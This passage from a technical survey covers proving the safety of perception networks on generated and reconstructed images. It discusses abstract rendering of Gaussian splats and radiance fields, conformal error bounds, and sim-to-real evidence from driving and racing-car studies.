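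Repetition may be the worst obstacle, because each denoising step passes any looseness in the bounds on to the next. If each step makes the bounds 20% wider than they should be, they are about 9,000 times too wide after 50 steps. Joining the steps into one network preserves more relations, as it did for the braking car, but the practical limit in that case was three copies of a much smaller network. Procedures that add fresh noise at every step also need new inputs each time, about 819,000 over 50 steps with the compressed noise.

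Distillation could remove the repetition. A small generator could be trained to imitate the diffusion model in a single step, as Katz and colleagues did with their convolutional GAN, and only the small generator would be used in the proof. The proof would then depend on both how well the small generator copies the diffusion model and how well the diffusion model matches real images. The small generator would also have to be simple enough to bound, and the results from Hanspal and Lomuscio suggest that this would make its images less realistic.

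Another weakness of the GANs above is that they generate each image separately, so the car ahead can change colour or shape at every update. Cai and colleagues mention video GANs as a possible next step. If a video GAN kept the car's appearance fixed throughout a journey, the proof would no longer have to cover these impossible sequences.

But the verifier would then have to track the appearance from one step to the next as part of the state. In the braking example, dividing each of the four latent values into 10 pieces would increase the number of cells from 10,000 to 100 million. A video model that draws each frame from the previous one is even harder to handle, because the whole previous image becomes part of the state and the verifier again has to track thousands of pixels.

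## Proving properties in scenes reconstructed from photographs

Software fits a three-dimensional scene to a set of photographs, and a fixed procedure then draws the scene from any viewpoint. All the images show the same scene, unlike those from a GAN that draws each frame separately, so a parked car is the same car from every position. The camera's position and direction have a physical meaning, as in a programmed renderer, but the shapes and colours are fitted to the photographs.

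### Radiance fields and Gaussian splats

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns the density at that point (how strongly it blocks light) and the colour it shows in that direction. To draw a pixel, the procedure follows a ray from the camera, evaluates the network at many points along it, and converts each density into an opacity a between 0 and 1. It then blends the colours c from front to back:

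a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

If the first point has opacity 0.8, everything behind it shares the remaining 20% of the pixel. The survey *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations* (2026) describes how the network is fitted. The program draws the same views as the photographs, then adjusts the network by gradient descent to reduce the difference in colour between the drawn views and the photographs.

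Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a list of soft-edged ellipsoids called splats. Each splat has a centre, an opacity, a colour and a covariance matrix, which sets its size, shape and orientation. The renderer projects each splat onto the image as an ellipse that fades outwards along a bell curve. At each pixel, it sorts the splats by depth and blends them with the same formula used for radiance fields. Splats are faster to draw than radiance fields, and they are easier to edit because an object such as a tree is a particular group of splats.

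The soft edges help with verification because a splat fades in, avoiding the jumps that a triangle's edge causes. Jumps remain only where two overlapping splats swap depth order.

Photographs alone don't determine the size of a scene, since a model village can give the same pictures as a real one. Someone has to supply a known length, such as the width of a runway, to define a range such as "10 cm to either side".

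### Carrying a range of cameras through the drawing procedure

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the images that a splat scene produces when the camera's position and direction vary over a range. The method is sound and propagates bounds through the drawing procedure to produce an abstract image, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's colour. A second paper, also called *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to radiance fields and to proofs about networks.

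Most steps are additions and multiplications, which CROWN, an existing program for computing linear bounds, already handles. It also handles the division by depth in projection. For depths between 10 and 11 m, the straight line joining the ends of the curve 1/Z is at most about 0.0002 above it. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a gap of that size shifts a point 1 m to the right of the camera's axis by about a tenth of a pixel. Three other operations needed new methods.

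The first is a matrix inverse. To compute how far a splat has faded at a given pixel, the procedure inverts the splat's projected 2 × 2 covariance matrix X. The standard method divides by the determinant, and the bounds become very wide if the determinant could be close to zero. Li and colleagues choose a fixed matrix X₀ in the middle of the range and use a Taylor series around it:

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹(I + Δ + Δ² + Δ³ + …), where Δ = −(X − X₀)X₀⁻¹

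They stop at Δᵏ, usually with k = 8, and add an error allowance of

‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖)

The same method works for ordinary numbers. If we invert 1.2 around 1, Δ is −0.2, and the terms up to Δ² add up to 1 − 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.84. The allowance for the remaining terms is 0.008/0.8 = 0.01, so the answer lies between 0.83 and 0.85. The true value is 0.833. The series converges only if ‖Δ‖ is below 1, so the program splits any range that is too wide. For one example matrix, whose entries vary by up to 0.4, the standard method gives bounds of width 1.22, the series gives 0.70, and sampling gives 0.66.

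Long, thin splats still lead to loose bounds because their matrices are nearly singular. In one case, an entry of the matrix varied by about 1% and the matching entry of the inverse varied by 37%. Li and colleagues refitted that scene with a penalty on thin splats and got much tighter bounds. This fix is reasonable, but it changes the scene to suit the verifier, so one should check that the new scene still matches the photographs. The penalty might well make thin objects such as railings and cables harder to reproduce.

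### Depth comparisons in place of sorting

Sorting causes a different problem. If two splats' depth ranges overlap, a verifier that bounds the sorted list has to allow either splat in either place, so it can count the same splat twice.

Ji and colleagues give an example with two white splats, one with opacity 0.8 at depth x and one with opacity 0.5 at depth x + 1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The 0.8 splat is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But the depth ranges taken separately, −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, overlap, so they don't determine which splat is in front. Each place in the sorted list then gets an opacity between 0.5 and 0.8, which gives bounds of 0.6 and 1.2 on the pixel's brightness, even though white is 1.

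Their solution is to compare each pair of splats directly. The fraction of light that gets through to splat i is

Tᵢ = product over all j of (1 − aⱼ · [dⱼ < dᵢ])

where d is depth and the bracket is 1 if splat j is in front of splat i and 0 if it isn't. This gives exactly the same image as sorting. In the example, the difference between the two depths is always 1 because x cancels, so the bounds are exactly 0.9. In real scenes the order of some pairs is uncertain and the bounds are looser.

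The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of splats, so 10,000 splats require 100 million comparisons per pixel. The program therefore processes the image in small tiles and the splats in batches. On one scene, larger batches cut the time from 256 to 91 seconds but raised memory use from about 10 to 21 gigabytes.

### Blending from back to front

In the blending formula, a₁ appears in every term. A verifier that bounds the terms separately can use a high a₁ in one and a low a₁ in another. Ji and colleagues rewrite the formula so that each opacity enters at only one step. The program starts at the back with a value of 0 and repeats

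value ← aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) · value

for each sample until it reaches the front. Their example has five samples on one ray, with the opacity of each uncertain by 0.1 either way:

| Sample | Colour | Opacity | Range after this sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (back) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.73 to 0.849 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.838 to 0.940 |
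| 1 (front) | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.826 to 0.926 |

At sample 3, for instance, the lowest possible value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.73, and the highest is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.849.

With the original formula, the bounds on the pixel are 0.780 and 1.029. The pixel cannot reach the upper bound, since no sample is brighter than 1.0. Ji and colleagues also tried 10,000 random sets of opacities and got values from 0.831 to 0.922, which missed both ends of the possible range. The new bounds are exact apart from rounding, so they are even better than this comparison suggests. Opacities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, from front to back, give 0.8266, and 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.9256.

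This form requires a fixed order, which samples along a ray always have. Splats keep their order when the camera moves without turning, because the procedure measures depth along the camera's axis and the movement changes every depth by the same amount. When the camera turns, the order can change, and the program has to use pairwise comparisons.

### How tight the abstract images are

Both papers measure tightness by the gap between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour, calculated as a distance in RGB space. A gap of 0 means the colour is certain, and the largest possible gap, √3 (about 1.73), means the pixel could be any colour. The table gives average gaps from Ji and colleagues.

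| Scene | Camera range | Bounds, splats | Bounds, NeRF | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drum kit | 0.1 m | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Toy bulldozer | 5.7° turn | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Pine trees | 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 10 m | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 1.7° roll | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 3% over-approximation error" compared with sampling, but the table supports that figure only as a best case. As a share of the largest possible gap, the excess over sampling ranges from about 3% to 21% for splats and from 2% to 17% for radiance fields. Some of this excess may be real variation that the samples missed, but probably not most of it. Every scene in the table has at least one pixel whose limits are almost as far apart as black and white.

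For the pine trees and the 10 m range, Li and colleagues reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 by using 200 pieces instead of 100, which increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. The images in that test were 72 × 72 pixels.

Ji and colleagues say the method handles scenes of up to 1 million splats, though the largest scene they list has 617,371. Li and colleagues list one with 878,217.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with the interval images that Habeeb and colleagues compute for triangle meshes. To do this, they fitted splats to images of two mesh scenes. They report that their method is 2 to 14 times faster, though the speedups in individual tests range from 1.3 to about 17 times. For the smallest camera movements, the two methods were about equally tight on average. But when the movement doubled in one pine-tree test, the average gap rose from 0.07 to 0.24 for splats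 and stayed at 0.05 for the mesh. Li and colleagues attribute this to the repeated multiplication of uncertain values in blending. Their method can also handle a camera that turns, which the mesh method can't.

### Proofs about three kinds of network

Ji and colleagues then passed abstract images to networks. In the first experiment, a camera circles an object at a fixed distance and height, and a classifier has to name the object correctly from every angle. They divided the circle into small pieces and used CROWN to try to prove the property on each one. They also tested sample images from each piece. If the classifier got any sample wrong, the piece contains a real failure in the reconstructed scene. A piece with no wrong samples and no proof is undecided.

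| Object | Scene type | Pieces | Passed sampling | Proved | Undecided | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | Splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 21.5% | 19.0 hours |
| Car | Splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 19.6% | 14.7 hours |
| Truck | Splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 39.9% | 16.1 hours |
| Airplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 2.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 33.8% | 2.0 hours |

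The airplane result is impressive for a realistic renderer and an ordinary classifier. A proof that holds from three quarters of all viewing angles is much more informative about a network than one that covers a pixel ball around a single photograph. The low figure for the NeRF airplane is mainly due to the classifier, which gave wrong answers in nearly three quarters of the pieces. The camera was also 36 m up instead of 10 m, so the row is weak evidence about whether splats or radiance fields are easier to verify.

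The computing time is less encouraging. Each piece of the airplane's circle covers 0.0001 radians, or about 4 mm of camera movement at a distance of 40 m, and only the angle varies. If the height also varied and needed 1,000 pieces, the 19 hours would become more than two years.

In the other two experiments, the camera moved along a straight line. One network estimated position, and its estimate had to be within 20% of the true value. The other was an object detector that had to report a box with at least a given confidence.

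| Object | Scene type | Position: passed sampling | Position: proved | Detection: passed sampling | Detection: proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | Splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 81.5% | 51.4% |
| Truck | Splats | 37.6% | 22.2% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Airplane | NeRF | 46.7% | 37.2% | 92.2% | 80.4% |
| Truck | NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 71.0% |

The detection results look better for radiance fields than for splats, but the required confidence was only 0.12 for radiance fields, compared with about 0.45 for splats. The requirement is also weak as Ji and colleagues describe it, because a confident box in the wrong part of the image would satisfy it.

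Ji and colleagues bound each pixel independently, a limitation they acknowledge. This brings back the two-pixel problem and causes some of the undecided pieces. A verifier could avoid part of that problem by keeping each pixel's linear bounds in terms of the camera's position and passing those bounds to the network.

### Moving and recolouring objects

The scene itself can vary as well as the camera. In a street scene, Li and colleagues selected the splats that make up two trees and let the trees shift by up to 1 m, change colour or become more transparent. Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of whole radiance fields. These ranges have clear meanings, but someone first has to decide which splats belong to which tree.

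Moving an object can also uncover surfaces that no photograph showed. *EVolSplat4D* (2026), which describes a method for reconstructing city streets, includes an example in which artefacts appeared on the previously hidden side of a vehicle after the researchers moved it 6 m sideways. A proof over a range of vehicle positions would cover those artefacts instead of the vehicle's actual side.

### When the reconstruction is wrong

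Ji and colleagues also state that their analysis assumes the reconstructed scene matches reality. This assumption matters more than how loose the bounds are, because a wrong scene can lead to a proof of something false about the real place, while loose bounds can only prevent a proof. For example, a cable across a street may be less than a pixel wide in most of the photographs. Leaving it out adds very little to the fitting error, so the reconstruction may not contain it. A verifier could then prove that a drone's network always steers safely through the reconstructed scene, even though the drone could hit the cable in the real street.

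The reconstructions in these experiments have sizeable errors. Ji and colleagues report a standard measure of similarity to reference images, which one can convert to a typical error per colour value. On a scale from 0 to 255, this error is about 10 steps for the airplane splat scene, 15 for the truck and 29 for the garden. The newest pixel-ball benchmark in the verification competition allows changes of at most 8 steps. Widening the limits in the abstract images to cover the reconstruction errors would probably leave few of the proofs valid.

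Little of the evidence so far comes from photographs of real places. Ji and colleagues describe one of their nine scenes, the garden, as real-world, but they did not prove any properties of a network in it. The airport scene comes from a simulator.

It is also hard to tell where a reconstruction is wrong. *GO-PRE* (2026) notes that standard radiance fields provide no measure of their own confidence. *PRIMU* (2025) makes a similar point about new views in general, noting that the image alone doesn't show whether it is close to the true scene or where it differs.

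Reconstruction errors are usually worst far from the original camera positions. This is a problem for proofs about lane keeping, which have to cover the views from a car that has drifted, because the recording car stays near the middle of its lane. *DriveSplat* (2025) tested reconstructions of recorded drives with the camera moved 1, 2 and 5 m from its original path. Its method beat the others at 1 and 2 m, but at 5 m all performed about the same, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of extrapolating that far from reconstruction alone. A newer method, *MCSplat* (2026), still produced artefacts in hidden or rarely seen areas when the camera was moved about 2 m to the left. The paper warns that using such scenes uncritically in safety evaluation could lead to overconfidence.

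Lighting is usually fixed as well. Each splat's stored colour includes the sunlight and shadow at the time of the photographs, and neither version of abstract rendering has a parameter for the sun. Changing the scene's hue doesn't move its shadows. A runway photographed in the morning would lack the aircraft shadow that confused TaxiNet in the afternoon. If the photographs did include that shadow, fitting the scene might make it part of the runway's colour, and it would then stay in place when the aircraft moved.

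### Statistical bounds on reconstruction error

Two papers from late 2026 bound the error of splat images against real photographs. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits from held-out examples. Chu, Pan and Shi (2026), in *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, proceed roughly as follows:

1. They set aside some photographs that play no part in fitting the scene.
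2. They draw the same views from the reconstruction and predict, for each pixel, how large the error is likely to be relative to other pixels.
3. For each photograph, they find the smallest number q such that the predicted errors, multiplied by q, are large enough for 90% of the pixels.
4. With nine photographs, they use the largest q for all new views.

A tenth view chosen in the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is at most a 10% chance that it needs a larger q than the other nine. With fewer than nine photographs, the method can't give a finite limit at this level.

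Counting by view was important. On 13 real scenes, a simpler method that pooled the pixels of all the photographs covered 89.9% of pixels, almost exactly as intended. But only 61.4% of views had at least 90% of their pixels covered, because the errors were concentrated in the difficult views. Counting by view raised that share to about 92%.

*QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each splat two extra numbers that describe its likely error and blends them as it blends colours. This produces an error limit for each pixel, which the method then corrects using held-out photographs. On one standard set of scenes, the correction raised the share of pixels within their limits from 69.6% to 89.6%, against a target of 90%. On another set, the average limit was about 0.093, or 24 steps out of 255. The guarantee is an average over pixels, so 90% coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular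 view.

Xu and colleagues point out that abstract rendering bounds how an image varies but not how far it is from the observed colours. It therefore complements the conformal bound of Chu and colleagues, but the two don't combine into a proof, which has to hold at every camera position in a range. The conformal guarantee holds on average over new views that resemble the held-out photographs, so it doesn't extend to a car that has drifted far from the recorded path. Even in a view that counts as covered, it leaves up to 10% of the pixels unbounded. In an 80 × 80 image that is up to 640 pixels, which is enough to contain a whole pedestrian.

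Another approach is to argue that the errors don't matter much. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes a robot whose safety monitor computes a safety score from a splat copy of the robot's surroundings, with object positions updated ten times a second. The paper argues that small artefacts can't suddenly change the monitor's verdict because the score has a Lipschitz constant of 2.31, which limits how fast the score can change as its input changes. But that constant is an empirical estimate, and the true one could be higher. Even with a correct constant, a small error can change the verdict when the score is close to the threshold, and the argument doesn't cover large errors such as a missing object.

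Flat scenes don't need a reconstruction, since Durand and colleagues can compute new views by warping a single real photograph. If the camera only rotates in place, the same warp is correct for scenes of any shape, because rotation doesn't reveal anything hidden behind an object.

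## How far generated images are from real ones

A proof about generated images is relevant to a real road only if real images resemble the generated ones. Real and generated images can differ in two ways. A content gap is a difference in the situations they show. For example, if no scene in the set has a fallen branch on the road, no parameter value describes a real photograph with one. An appearance gap is a difference in how the same situation looks. The dim camera in the two-pixel example caused an appearance gap, because the spot's position was within the allowed range and only its brightness was wrong.

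An engineer can look for content gaps by comparing the scene description with accident reports or recorded drives. Finding appearance gaps requires comparing a real image with a generated image of the same situation, because these gaps don't show up in any list of scenes. The main criterion is whether the network under test gives similar outputs for both images.

### Why a realistic look is weak evidence

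People are poor judges of whether the differences between generated and real images affect a neural network's output. Adversarial examples show that a network can give different outputs for two images that look identical to a person. Obvious differences can also have no effect, as when a lane-keeping network may produce the same output even though the trees look flat and unrealistic.

The usual automatic score is a Fréchet distance, which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A standard network reduces each image to a list of features, and the score compares the features' averages and spreads. With a single feature, it would be

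(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation in each collection. The version for video, the Fréchet video distance, uses features of short clips.

The score compares generated and real images as collections, so it doesn't measure whether each image shows the scene it should. Suppose a generator draws the car 1 m to the right of the centreline when the requested position is 1 m to the left, and 1 m to the left when it is 1 m to the right. If both requests are equally common, its images as a collection are the same as a perfect generator's, so the distance is 0. But a network that estimates the car's position perfectly from these images will differ from the label by 2 m every time.

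### Comparing what the network does

A better test is to photograph a real scene, measure its parameters s, generate g(s) and run the same network on both images. If the two outputs never differ by more than d, a proof about the generated images also holds for the real ones, with d added to its tolerance. For example, if a network's position estimate is within 20 cm of the true position on every generated image and d is 5 cm, the estimate is within 25 cm on the real images. In practice, d comes from a limited number of image pairs, so the result is statistical. The test also requires measuring the car's true position for every photograph.

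When a network steers a car, each decision changes the next image it receives. A small error repeated in the same direction can push the car off the road, while larger errors in alternating directions may cancel out. Researchers therefore also compare whole simulated runs with real ones. This tests the whole simulation, including its model of how the car moves, so a mismatch doesn't show that the images caused it.

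### Simulated cases on a real test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, replayed simulated cases with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned part of the site and built a detailed copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

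Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was informative. If its results were unrelated to those on the track and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

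Individual runs matched much less well. In one of the safe cases, the car came no closer than 5.85 m in simulation but came within 1.94 m in one track run. In another, the minimum distance was 4.78 m in simulation and ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m across the track runs. Some of this spread arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To allow for such differences, the team used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run five more times. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in place or time. Two paths that differ by 1 m at a single point have a distance of 1, and so do two identical paths that are 1 second apart. If this distance could be bounded for every run, a property proved in simulation with enough margin would also hold for the real car. The average distances between the real and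 simulated paths were 5 to 11, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation is not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. They also noticed that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

The study provides little evidence about camera images, because Apollo, the driving software, detected obstacles with a laser scanner. A detection failure probably caused only one of the six unsafe runs, although that run ended in the collision. The researchers attribute four of the others to bad planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

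Habeeb and colleagues support their proofs in synthetic scenes by citing transfer studies of this kind, in which most behaviour that was safe in simulation was also safe on a real track. But their scenes are made of unlit triangles and are much cruder than the simulated copy of GoMentum, so the track results don't indicate how their networks would react to a real photograph.

### Small cars on a virtual and a physical track

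In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16 scale car with a camera around an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They made a virtual copy of the track from a photograph and matched the virtual camera's lens, height and frame rate to those of the real one. They trained three network designs to keep the car on the track, each once on 30 virtual laps and once on 30 physical laps. All six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

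In this ordinary driving, the distributions of steering angles on the two tracks were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions differed. Comparing only steering angles would have missed this difference. The physical cars made sharper and more frequent corrections, possibly because of noisier images or because of a delay between a steering command and the wheels' response, which the simulator lacked.

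The team then ran 642 single laps while altering the images in the same way on both tracks. Most alterations were standard digital corruptions, such as blur or artificial fog, at five strengths. The rest were adversarial patterns computed to push the steering to one side.

| Change to the images | Laps on each track | Virtual laps without a failure | Physical laps without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
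| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast, brightness, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

The totals for the five kinds of corruption were close, with 88 virtual and 79 physical successes out of 285, but the results for individual kinds differed greatly. Changes to contrast, brightness and saturation did much more harm on the physical track, while adversarial patterns did more harm in simulation. Lap by lap, the outcome was equally severe on both tracks for 58% of the corruptions, worse on the physical track for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%.

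For a proof, the worrying cases are safe in simulation but fail in reality. In a study by Stocco and colleagues, the physical car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 conditions in which the virtual car succeeded. They measured the virtual network's uncertainty by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its steering varied. Physically testing only the half of these conditions with the highest uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

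However, the virtual and physical cars ran different networks, which had the same design but were trained on different images. The study therefore shows how well simulated tests of a design predict physical failures. A proof is about one trained network, and the study doesn't show how the same trained network reacts to a generated image and to its real counterpart.

### A verified racing car and its laser scanner

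In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved properties of a small racing car's controllers and then drove the car. The car used a laser scanner instead of a camera, but their model of the scanner worked like a very simple programmed renderer. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the model returns d/cos α, which is 2 m for a wall 1 m away and an angle of 60°.

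The researchers trained twelve networks to steer using 21 such rays. They tried to prove that, from any starting position in a range 20 cm wide, each network would keep the car at least 30 cm from the walls during 7 seconds of driving that included a right-angled corner. They succeeded for seven networks. For the other five, the verifier ran out of time or crashed.

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When such a surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. Each network drove the car ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counts as safe here if the car didn't hit a wall.

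| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Two verified networks accounted for most of the failures. Each was safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces covered, but when they were uncovered, one was safe in two runs and the other in none.

In the covered hallway, the unverified networks did as well as the verified ones, so the table gives little support for Ivanov and colleagues' claim that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. This result doesn't count against verification either, because a network with an unfinished proof may still be safe. The results more clearly show a mismatch between the proofs, which assumed a scanner that never loses a ray, and the real scanner, which lost several.

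After seeing the fault, the team imitated it in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, and tested four of the networks again. These were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs, and in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of the ten real runs with uncovered surfaces, so the simulation with missing rays separated the fragile networks from the sturdier ones. Training a network to cope with the missing rays didn't work. A later paper, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), used the recordings from the real car to train a model of the scanner's noise, together with a filter that cleans up the scans. It then verified the car with both, so the input set combined programmed geometry with learned sensor errors.

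### What people see in images from learned generators

Much of the evidence on learned image generators comes from asking people what the images show. Riccio and Tonella had five testing tools produce images that a classifier got wrong, and two people then judged each image. Of the five, DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use learned generators. DeepJanus is closer to a programmed renderer, since it stores a digit's outline as control points, moves the points and draws the result.

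| Tool | Handwritten digits: valid | Handwritten digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

"Label kept" is the share of valid images in which people still saw the intended digit. The danger is clearest in Sinvad's results for house numbers, where nine out of ten images looked like proper house numbers, but people saw the intended digit in only 9% of those. This means that what counted as a classifier mistake often wasn't one. DeepJanus did just as badly on house numbers, so readable parameters don't prevent this problem if the program can move a digit's outline until it becomes another digit.

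The tools inflate these rates by searching for mistakes, because a classifier that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is counted as wrong. A verifier also searches for mistakes, so mislabelled images will be much more common among its counterexamples than in the input set as a whole.

Automatic validity checks can't replace people here. The two in the study measured how closely an image resembles the classifier's training data, and neither checked whether the label had changed. They rejected at least 99% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, though people could read many of them. They also accepted all of Sinvad's pizza images, but people judged only 60% of those valid.

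Maryam and colleagues compared VAEs, GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They started from latent values whose images the classifier labelled correctly, and changed these values step by step until it mislabelled the image. Each percentage below is the share of the resulting images in which people recognised the intended class, for the larger of two step sizes.

| Subject | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
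| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The VAE's good results for teddy bears and pizzas are based on 14 and 25 images respectively, because it rarely produced a usable starting image. The diffusion model did much better than the GANs on photographs, but some of its realistic images did not show the intended object. People accepted 94% of its teddy-bear images as valid but saw a teddy bear in only 56% of those.

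The diffusion model did best on the small photographs, but it is also the hardest of the three to verify.

### Repainting simulator frames

Some teams keep a programmed simulator for the geometry and use a learned model to change how its images look. The simulator still determines where the road is and how the car moves. In principle, this makes the images look more like real ones without changing their labels.

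CycleGAN is often used for the repainting. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) explains that it trains one network to turn simulated images into realistic ones and another to turn them back, and penalises any difference between the original image and the one converted back. It therefore needs no matched pairs of simulated and real photographs. But the penalty alone doesn't keep the labels correct. If one network shifts every lane 1 m to the left and the other shifts it back, the penalty is zero even though every repainted image no longer matches its label. Lane distortion is a known problem, and *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) describes an attempt to prevent it by adding a measure of image similarity to the training of a related model.

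Stocco and colleagues found a good way to check whether an image's label is still correct after repainting. They repainted virtual images of their track with CycleGAN and trained a network to estimate the car's position from the repainted images. On 6,638 real images taken at known positions, the network's average error was 2.34 cm, about 4% of the track's width, so the repainting must have kept the road roughly in place. The virtual track closely matched the real one, which probably made this easier than it would be on public roads.

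Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, repainted frames from a driving simulator to show new weather, seasons and places. They compared three methods:

- In instruction editing, the model follows a command such as "change season to autumn" and may alter the whole image.
- In inpainting, it repaints everything except the road, whose pixels it copies unchanged.
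- In inpainting with refinement, it then reworks the whole image so that the road fits its new surroundings.

Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method. Inpainting did best, as expected, because it can't move the road. However, a road copied from a daytime frame keeps its daytime brightness even if the model paints a night scene around it. People found the images produced by refinement most realistic, but refinement can change the shape of the road.

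The team therefore added an automatic check. A separate network marks the road in the original and repainted images, and the program discards the repainted image if the two areas differ too much. For 87 image pairs, enough people agreed on whether the road was the same. The check accepted 51 of these pairs, and people saw a different road in 3 of them (6%). It also rejected 16 pairs in which people saw the same road. That 6% error rate is tolerable in a test whose failures someone will review, but not in a proof, where a single mislabelled image can make the proof fail for a correct network. A check of the road alone would also miss a pedestrian or traffic light the model painted over.

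Diffusion models take seconds per frame and can make successive frames look quite different, so Baresi and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN to imitate each combination of editing method and driving condition. With these CycleGANs, they found 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own weather and lighting. Instruction editing exposed the most failures, although people rated its images the least realistic. In a dust storm, in a forest and at night, one of the systems failed 74 times with instruction editing and 10 times with inpainting. Baresi and colleagues suggest that either the odd-looking images misled the systems or the conditions were further from the training data. Only real driving in such conditions would show how many of the 600 failures matter.

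Even a perfect repainting can make a label wrong. If a dry road is repainted as a snowy one, the correct steering may change because tyres grip less on snow, but the simulator still computes the motion for a dry road. Baresi and colleagues excluded conditions in which they expected this to happen.

### Learned driving simulators

A learned driving simulator, or world model, generates the next video frames from earlier frames and the car's planned movements, so it replaces both the equations of motion and the renderer. Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA have built such models. Other designs are mixed, such as DriveArena, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes as a traffic manager paired with a model that generates the car's view.

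In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models do what the driver commands. They chose Vista (2024) and Epona (2025) because anyone can run and steer them. They gave each model 400 real starting clips, each with one of eight types of manoeuvre to carry out. A separate network then estimated the car's path in the generated video. On real clips, its estimates were off by 0.77 m on average.

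| Measure | Vista | Epona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
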